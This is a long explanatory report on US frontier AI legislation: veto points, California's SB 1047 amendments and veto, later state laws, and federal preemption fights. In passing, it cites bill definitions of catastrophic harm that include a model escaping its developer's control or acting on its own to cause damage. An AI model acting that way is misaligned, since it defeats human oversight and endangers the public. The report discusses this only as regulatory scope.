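# US veto points and frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to the federal preemption fights

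## Frontier AI bills, veto points and preemption

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places duties on the companies that develop such models. Legislators in US states and in Congress have written these bills since early 2024. Over the same period, other legislators, later joined by the White House, have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Both sides have had difficulty because a proposal has to get past committees, two chambers, a governor or president and often a judge. Political scientists call each of these a veto point, a stage in lawmaking at which a person or body can stop a proposal that others support.

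In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). By late November, Congress had passed neither its own frontier law nor a law displacing the states' laws. These fights concern restraint, meaning binding duties or limits on frontier model developers, and deregulation, meaning the removal of such duties or a bar on governments imposing them.

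### What the bills require

Frontier AI bills usually start with a computing threshold. The California, New York and Illinois laws and a House draft of June 2026 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the four texts, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue or spending thresholds then put the heaviest duties on the richest firms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has three tiers, the first of which places some duties on every developer above the computing threshold. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

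The FRONTIER Act addresses catastrophic harm, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed materially to the harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Most of the duties are to publish documents. The Institute for Law & AI uses "transparency" here to mean publishing a safety framework, which describes how a company assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card, which accompanies the release of a particular model. The state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework, but they do not set a level of safety. A company can therefore comply by carrying out a modest plan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'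 *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as checking firms against their own standards.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and require large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

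Developers can be liable for fines and for damages. State fines for breaking the rules run up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The federal bills mostly leave damages for people harmed by a model to existing law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

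A few provisions go well beyond paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days if based on a preliminary finding, or a renewable 90 days if based on a full finding.

### Where a bill can die

A state bill starts with a sponsor and goes to a committee on its subject. The chair may decline to schedule it, and the members may vote it down or amend it until it does much less than its sponsor intended. A bill that costs the state money then goes to a fiscal committee. In California, the appropriations committees hold costly bills on a suspense file, a list from which they pass, amend or kill bills together. If a bill gets through committee, the chamber's leaders must call a vote and a majority of the chamber must support it. The second chamber repeats the process,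 and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to agree.

Then the bill reaches the governor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber in California and New York and three-fifths in Illinois. Governors can also use the threat of a veto to bargain with the legislature. In New York, this bargaining often produces a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes a bill the governor has signed. After the governor signs a bill, opponents can ask a court to block the law or a later legislature to repeal it.

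Most bills in Congress never leave committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July 2026, and in September LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it as pending at Energy and Commerce. A bill that leaves committee needs House leadership to give it floor time, and then a simple majority. Passing the Senate is harder because opponents can filibuster, or extend debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. All unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

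Sponsors have looked for ways around these stages. Budget reconciliation lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority, though senators can use the Byrd rule to have non-budgetary provisions struck out. Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that few members dare to block. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports in November 2025 that House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence authorisation bill to override state AI laws.

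### Why a veto point favours the law already in force

The political scientist Ellen Immergut made the idea of veto points well known with a 1990 article on health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Doctors in all three countries objected to national schemes, with very different success. Immergut attributed the difference to their opportunities to block legislation rather than to the strength of the medical profession. In Switzerland opponents could force a referendum, but in Sweden they had no way to block the plans of a cabinet with a secure parliamentary majority.

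George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), counts actors instead of stages. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, and adding one can never make change easier. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for no duties on developers, to 10, for very strict ones. A legislature wants 8 and a governor wants 3, and each accepts any bill that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is, meaning the law that stays in force if the bill fails. If the status quo is 0, the governor will sign anything up to 6 but will veto a bill at 7, leaving the law at 0. If they instead agree on 5, the law then stays there because the legislature will reject anything lower and the governor anything higher, although neither would have chosen 5 alone.

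A veto point can block regulation or protect it, depending on the law already in place. No state had a frontier AI law when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, in September 2024, so the veto spared developers new duties. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53. For Congress to displace it, a bill needs a House majority, normally 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and SB 53 stands if the bill fails at any of these steps. The Senate's July 2025 vote against a multi-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws falls between these cases. No state had yet enacted a frontier law, so on frontier models the vote preserved the states' freedom to write one.

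This protection works only against opponents who must get through the blocked stage, and a state can always weaken its own law. Colorado did so in May 2026, when it replaced a broader AI statute with a narrower one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

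### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sets out the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court recognises.

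Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court later held that this prevented states from regulating how airlines advertise fares.

In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that states cannot add their own, even rules that agree with the federal ones. Federal law requires noncitizens to carry registration documents. Arizona also made it a state crime not to carry them, and the Supreme Court struck that provision down in 2012.

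Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The Court's example of the first kind is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, so growers could not lawfully sell any avocados.

The difference between express and implied preemption matters a good deal for AI. Courts infer field and conflict preemption, which are both implied, from an existing federal scheme. Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute, so a challenger has to find the conflict in some other federal law. The Federal Trade Commission took this approach in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil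 liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Supreme Court has warned judges, as Adkins and colleagues recount, against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into tensions between state laws and federal aims. That warning helps the states, but the Court has applied its presumption against preemption so unevenly that they can't count on it.

### A federal standard or no rule

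Supporters of preemption usually cite uniformity and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters. Both arguments are hard to judge without knowing what Congress would replace the state laws with.

The airline statute removed most federal economic controls on domestic air travel and barred states from imposing their own. For car safety, a federal standard applies, and states may not enforce a different one. Both arrangements give companies a single national regime, but carmakers still have to meet a safety standard.

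Like the airline statute, the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 was deregulatory. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems, without imposing federal duties on developers in exchange. The FRONTIER Act, in its July 2026 form, would bar new state duties on frontier developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would also impose federal duties in each area.

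Such a swap can tighten or loosen the rules, depending on the details. The June 2026 House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. But it would also have required outside verifiers with federal licences, which no state did, and it would have applied in the many states with no frontier law.

A single bill can also displace state rules while imposing federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists California's AB 2013 among the laws that the June draft would displace. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. The draft would have kept transparency duties only for frontier companies, so a start-up would have been freed from the state requirement without facing a federal one.

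In November 2026 Trahan proposed a different arrangement called "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. A true floor can't lower anyone's duties, but somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Broadband Breakfast lists that among the open questions for the next Congress.

### Timeline, February 2024 to November 2026

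- **7 February 2024:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **17 May 2024:** Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signs a broad AI Act aimed at high-risk uses of AI.
- **August 2024:** California's legislature passes SB 1047.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **22 May 2025:** The US House passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
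- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, a frontier bill.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, with changes agreed for the following year.
- **9 January 2026:** The Justice Department forms a task force to sue over state AI laws, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) records.
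- **20 March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **14 May 2026:** Polis signs a weaker replacement for Colorado's AI Act.
- **4 June 2026:** Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the Obernolte–Trahan draft.
- **June 2026:** A second executive order sets up voluntary federal testing of frontier models before release.
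- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on its preemption statement.
- **6 July 2026:** Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signs SB 315, which adds annual outside audits.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **October 2026:** Democrats in Congress release a liability draft and a framework on catastrophic risk.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win the House for the Congress that opens in January 2027.
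- **19 November 2026:** Trahan publishes a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption.

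## How California's committees narrowed SB 1047

Six committees and both chambers of California's legislature voted on SB 1047 in 2024. None rejected it, but they did change it. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, amended it at least nine times between March and August. The best-known changes came from a committee whose formal job is to check what bills cost the state.

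### What the bill first required

The text Wiener introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, even if trained with less computing power. It had no dollar threshold, although the law firm Akin Gump, in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), put the cost of training such a model at over $100 million.

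Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. The bill listed mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, at least that much damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of similar severity.

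A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down fully, and follow a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The developer also had to audit its own compliance, using outsiders "as appropriate", and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, the developer could not train or release the model.

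A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write standards, review the certifications and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. A court could also order a company to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also included provisions that had little to do with model safety, such as a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices.

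### Changes before August

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the first hearing on 2 April, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's three sponsors. Most opponents at that stage were industry associations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, made the safety determination optional, so that it worked as an exemption for developers who wanted one.

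The bill met little resistance in the Senate. A second policy committee approved it on 23 April, and Senate Appropriations voted 7 to 0 on 6 May to place it on the suspense file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May.

In the Assembly, the June amendments broadened the bill in some ways and narrowed it in others. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a bill without the exemption, so the full set of duties would apply to every covered model. The amendments also required outside audits from 2028 and created a Board of Frontier Models. But they limited coverage to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power, a threshold that would exclude more models as computing got cheaper. If a training run cost $120 million one year and the price of computing then halved, a developer could repeat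 the run for $60 million and have no duties under the bill. The privacy committee passed the bill 8 to 0, and the Assembly's judiciary committee passed it 9 to 1.

### How the suspense file works

Costly bills reach an appropriations committee only after the policy committees have passed them. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said at one hearing that it "does not look at policy issues" and considers only what a bill would cost to implement, according to a transcript from the news outlet CalMatters. If the cost exceeds the committee's threshold, members vote to place the bill on the suspense file. The committee usually votes on the whole file in one sitting, in May or August. It hears no new testimony, because the bills have already had their hearings.

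On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee had 315 bills on its list. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) records that the chair, Buffy Wicks, warned of a tight state budget and then read out each bill's fate, in alphabetical order by author. One motion covered all the bills that were to pass. Wicks assigned each of them a standard tally, such as "B roll call" or "Republicans not voting", instead of calling the roll again.

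SB 1047 came up near the end of the hearing. In one sentence, Wicks said it would pass with author's amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. She did not mention that the Frontier Model Division was gone or that the legal standard for developers had changed. The text of most amendments would go online the following Monday. The official results list, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), gives only "Do pass as amended".

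The committee gave even less explanation for the bills that died. It held a proposal for an AI research hub, a bill on AI-generated images and three of Wiener's other bills without giving reasons or taking a roll call. Neither the transcript nor the results list shows who made these choices, though the speed of the reading suggests the chair had settled them beforehand. A bill can therefore die on the suspense file without any member publicly voting against it. The Assembly committee was still using the procedure in August 2026, when CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026) recorded 293 bills on the list.

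### The August amendments

The table compares SB 1047 before the August amendments with the version that went to the governor. It draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and on the enrolled bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division, with a five-member board | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes its main tasks, with a nine-member board |
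| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Statements to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Fines on developers for safety violations | Available without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Injunctions available, but neither remedy named |
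| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the division | Published with redactions; attorney general can see the full versions |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations, and fines for knowing misrepresentation |
| Fine-tuning another firm's model | No permanent dollar threshold | No developer duties below $10 million of computing |
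| Uniform pricing | Required | Removed |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The final bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds mattered most for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because small developers could adapt one without coming under the bill.

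"Reasonable assurance" required a developer's protocol to justify confidence that its model would not cause a disaster. "Reasonable care", which replaced it, concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, and Calvin describes it as the most common standard in existing injury law. If a company ran every test that a sensible competitor would have run, and its model still helped with an attack that nobody had foreseen, the company would probably have met the standard of care. Under the earlier wording, it would have been easier to argue that the protocol had never offered enough assurance.

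Courts could now impose fines for breaches of the safety duties only in cases of death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But the attorney general could still seek an injunction before harm occurred, and the final text dropped the February wording that had tied injunctions to harm or imminent risk. Calvin responded to worries about this by saying that California courts already grant injunctions only where someone threatens to cause irreparable injury.

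### Who asked for what

Many of the August changes match requests that Anthropic (2024), the company that makes Claude, sent to Wicks on 23 July. Anthropic said it would support the bill if the legislature made all of its proposed changes. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety had few established practices, so the state could easily penalise companies for departing from rules that turned out to be wrong. It proposed to let companies decide what went into their safety protocols, punish them for lying about those protocols, and make them share liability if a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

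Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the references to perjury, remove the pricing rules and set a clearer threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener's amendments made all four changes, but they did not give Anthropic the 15 days it wanted for reporting incidents or remove the duty on cloud providers to check customers' identities. Others also influenced the amendments, which Calvin credits to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

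On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, and no amendment in Sacramento could have satisfied it. It argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, in which the federal government had the expertise, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI named the safety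 protocols and the new board, it objected to a state running them, not to how they would work. Anthropic also saw a case for federal rules, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Former OpenAI employees disagreed with the company. The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warned Newsom and legislative leaders that firms racing to build systems smarter than humans might create risks of unprecedented cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons.

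Academics were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt university research and open models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested heavily in AI start-ups, campaigned against it.

Congressional opposition came largely from Wiener's own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in early August that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. On 15 August, the day of the suspense hearing, Lofgren and other members of the state's delegation urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still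 saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made use of the split by citing Lofgren in its own letter to Newsom.

### Weaker or more workable

The argument that the amendments weakened SB 1047 is mostly about when fines applied. After the August amendments, a company with a flimsy safety plan risked a court order, but no fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed. The threat of a fine is most useful while a company is still writing its plan, because money paid after a mass-casualty attack does little for the victims. The attorney general would also have had no specialist division to point out violations. And a duty of "reasonable care" added less to existing law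 than "reasonable assurance" would have, because California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis noted.

Some of the weakening came before August. The February version would have required developers without a safety determination to implement all the guidance the bill covered, including guidance from the new division. By July, according to Anthropic, they would only have had to consider it.

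But the final text kept the main prohibition, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Developers still needed a protocol and a way to shut the model down, and had 72 hours to report an incident. Some duties became stricter. Outside audits would begin in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, and the public would see redacted protocols and audit reports. Anthropic thought companies like itself could manage the burden, and expected that tying liability to the quality of a developer's protocol would encourage better ones. It had an interest in this approach, since it already had a protocol and some competitors did not.

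The "workable" reading is more convincing about what developers would have had to do, while the "weaker" reading is more convincing about the consequences for noncompliance. Those consequences would have depended heavily on how willing judges were to issue an injunction over a model that had not yet harmed anyone. Even so, the narrowed bill required more than the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted, which set no level of safety that developers must meet.

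### The final votes

The Assembly passed the narrower bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the broader version in May. The amendments may have kept some supporters, but opposition still grew over the summer.

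Counts of the Assembly vote published at the time differ slightly. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* first reported 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. Forty-eight votes was more than the 41 needed to pass the bill, but six short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto that Newsom issued on 29 September.

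## The governor's veto of SB 1047

The legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he had until 30 September to act. If he had done nothing, the bill would have become law and taken effect in January 2026, according to *Regulating the Future*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

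### The veto message and the replies to it

Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation but objected to SB 1047's approach. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He also rejected OpenAI's view that states should not address national security risks.

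The bill applied to models based on the cost and computing power of their training. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". Supporters did not believe this was his reason. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that opponents had demanded guarantees that it would spare small companies, and that supporters had gladly given them.

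Newsom had a technical point, since developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it to imitate the large one. But that is a reason to add rules for small models. A partial law makes people less safe only if it leads them to neglect the dangers it doesn't cover, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. On this view, a small model that helps run an electrical grid deserves more scrutiny than a large one that answers customers' questions.

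Zvi replied that the bill did not regulate functions. It required developers to consider whether a model was safe to release, and after release anyone could use a general-purpose model for almost any function. A developer that had published the model's weights could not control what people did with them. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of terrorists adapting a Meta model, who would be unlikely to comply with California's rules on use. The supporters' argument is stronger for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Rules on use work well for a hospital or an insurer, which a regulator can find and fine, but they do little to stop someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

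Newsom's remaining objection was that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement doesn't show how large the risks are, and there was little data on disasters that had not yet happened. But the bill would have produced some data by requiring developers to test their models and record the results before release.

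Wiener also thought the veto message contradicted itself by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. His criticism has some merit, since covering small models would have extended the law to more companies, while exempting low-risk uses would have narrowed its scope. A law could do both, but Newsom did not describe one.

### The AI bills Newsom signed

Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), although the announcement lists 18. Most concern particular uses of AI. For example, they restrict deceptive election content and digital replicas of performers, and require health insurers that use AI in coverage decisions to consider a patient's individual circumstances.

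Two of the bills require disclosures from developers. AB 2013 is the training-data law that the June 2026 House draft would have displaced, and SB 942 requires companies to help people identify AI-generated content. SB 896 came closest to the subject of SB 1047. It directs the state's emergency services office to assess threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties, but it does not require developers to prevent such events. Newsom also announced that a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop guardrails.

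### Why the legislature did not override him

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. These are shares of the full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. A vote of 53 to 0 in the Assembly would fail, as NBC Bay Area's *Is the Governor's Veto Power Too Strong* pointed out.

SB 1047's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough to override the veto, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. According to FastDemocracy, 15 Assembly members had not voted, so supporters would have needed six more votes from among those members and the 16 who voted no.

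An override would have been unlikely even with those six votes. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses with more than two-thirds support. One of them, another Wiener bill, would have required licences for the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. It passed 70 to 0 and 38 to 2. Wiener called its veto "deeply bad" but did not ask for an override.

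The legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979, on a measure restricting insurance sales by bank holding companies. In February 1980 it overrode a line-item veto, by which a governor strikes out a single appropriation. These two overrides, both dated in *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024), explain why some accounts date the last override to 1979 and others to 1980. Dayen (2023) counts more than 8,700 vetoes between then and October 2023. Legislators have attempted at least one override since 1980. In January 2012 the Senate rejected, 13 to 22, a Republican motion to override Governor Jerry Brown's veto of a bill on state parks (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto*, 2012).

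For decades, Democrats would have needed Republican votes to override a governor's veto. They have held two-thirds of both houses for most of the time since the 2012 election, so party numbers no longer explain the lack of overrides. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that a governor who has lost an override vote tends to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted for the override. Members of a large majority are also easy to replace. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that some legislators are happy to have the governor kill a bill to avoid voting against it themselves.

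Habit also affects whether lawmakers override vetoes. In NSPR's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* (2015), former Assembly speaker John Pérez called the override a "legislative muscle" that can waste away through lack of use. He saw its disuse as an example of how term limits had shifted power to the governor.

Overrides may change how a governor behaves. After the legislature overrode Brown four times in eight months, he vetoed fewer bills in 1981 and 1982 than any governor in modern California history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California’s governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018). Newsom had little reason to fear an override.

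### A worked example of veto bargaining

Legislators who know that a governor can block a bill could send a weaker one that the governor will sign. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews the models political scientists have built to explain why vetoes happen anyway. The numbers in the example below are illustrative and are not estimates of anyone's real views.

On the earlier scale of strictness, the status quo is 0, the legislature's ideal is 8, and a governor whose ideal is 3 signs nothing above 6. If nobody expects an override and the legislature knows the governor's ideal, it sends a bill at 6 and the governor signs it. The possibility of a veto lowers the law from 8 to 6 even though no veto occurs, so a low number of vetoes doesn't show that a governor is weak.

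Now suppose lawmakers think the governor's ideal may be 5. A governor at 5 accepts anything up to 10, so would sign a bill at 8. In the table, the legislature's loss is the distance between 8 and the resulting law.

| Bill sent | Governor's ideal is 3 | Governor's ideal is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Governor signs; loss of 2 | Governor signs; loss of 2 |
| 8 | Governor vetoes; loss of 8 | Governor signs; no loss |

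Let *p* be the chance that the governor's ideal is 5. Sending 8 has an expected loss of 8 × (1 − *p*), while sending 6 has a certain loss of 2. Sending 8 is therefore better only if *p* is above three-quarters.

That threshold depends on how much lawmakers would have to give up to be sure of a signature. If the less willing governor's ideal were 1 instead of 3, the safe bill would be at 2, and the legislature would give up 6 by passing it. Gambling on 8 would then make sense whenever *p* was above one-quarter.

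Lawmakers may also get another try. Suppose they have an even chance of passing a bill at 6 the year after a veto, and that the delay itself adds no loss. The expected loss from a veto then falls from 8 to 5, and the threshold for *p* falls from three-quarters to three-fifths. But a governor at 5 would rather have 6 than 8. If the bill at 6 is more likely than not to pass after a veto, that governor does better to veto the bill at 8, even though they prefer it to no law. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

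### Explaining the veto

Lobbying or conviction could explain why Newsom disliked SB 1047, but not why legislators sent him a bill he would reject. They may have misjudged him, or some of them may have wanted a veto.

Wiener's account points to misjudgement. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. After the veto, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. He had spent the summer making concessions to companies and academics without knowing what Newsom would accept. Cameron and McCarty cite strong evidence that US presidents win concessions by threatening vetoes, but Newsom made his "chilling effect" remark after lawmakers had finished with the text. That day the bill's chances on Polymarket, a betting site, fell from 46% to 20%, according to Zvi,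 so bettors had evidently not known what Newsom would do.

But even 46% is well below three-quarters. At those odds, sending 8 in the example has an expected loss of about 4.3, more than twice the loss from sending 6. State lawmakers may have been more hopeful in August than bettors were in September, although members of California's congressional delegation had already called for a veto. The lawmakers may also have thought that any bill Newsom was sure to sign would be too weak to be worth passing, or that they could try again the next year.

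*The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2001) describes a legislature that provokes a veto on purpose. Voters are unsure of the president's views, so Congress sometimes passes a bill it knows he will reject to make him look extreme. SB 1047 was popular enough to be used this way. In a poll that Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of the bill, helped to word, Californians supported it by 62% to 25%, though few had thought much about it. But Newsom and the legislative majority belonged to the same party, and Wiener repeatedly amended the bill to win over critics, which would have made little sense if he had wanted it to fail.

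The timing of the predictions also counts against a staged veto. One researcher cited by Cameron and McCarty reasoned that journalists should be able to predict staged vetoes, and found that they had predicted most of the presidential vetoes he studied. Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Gibson Dunn considered the outcome unclear. SiliconANGLE (2024) called the veto unsurprising, but only after he had issued it. Kousser's suggestion is harder to rule out, because legislators who voted for SB 1047 hoping for a veto would look the same on the roll call as those who wanted it to become law.

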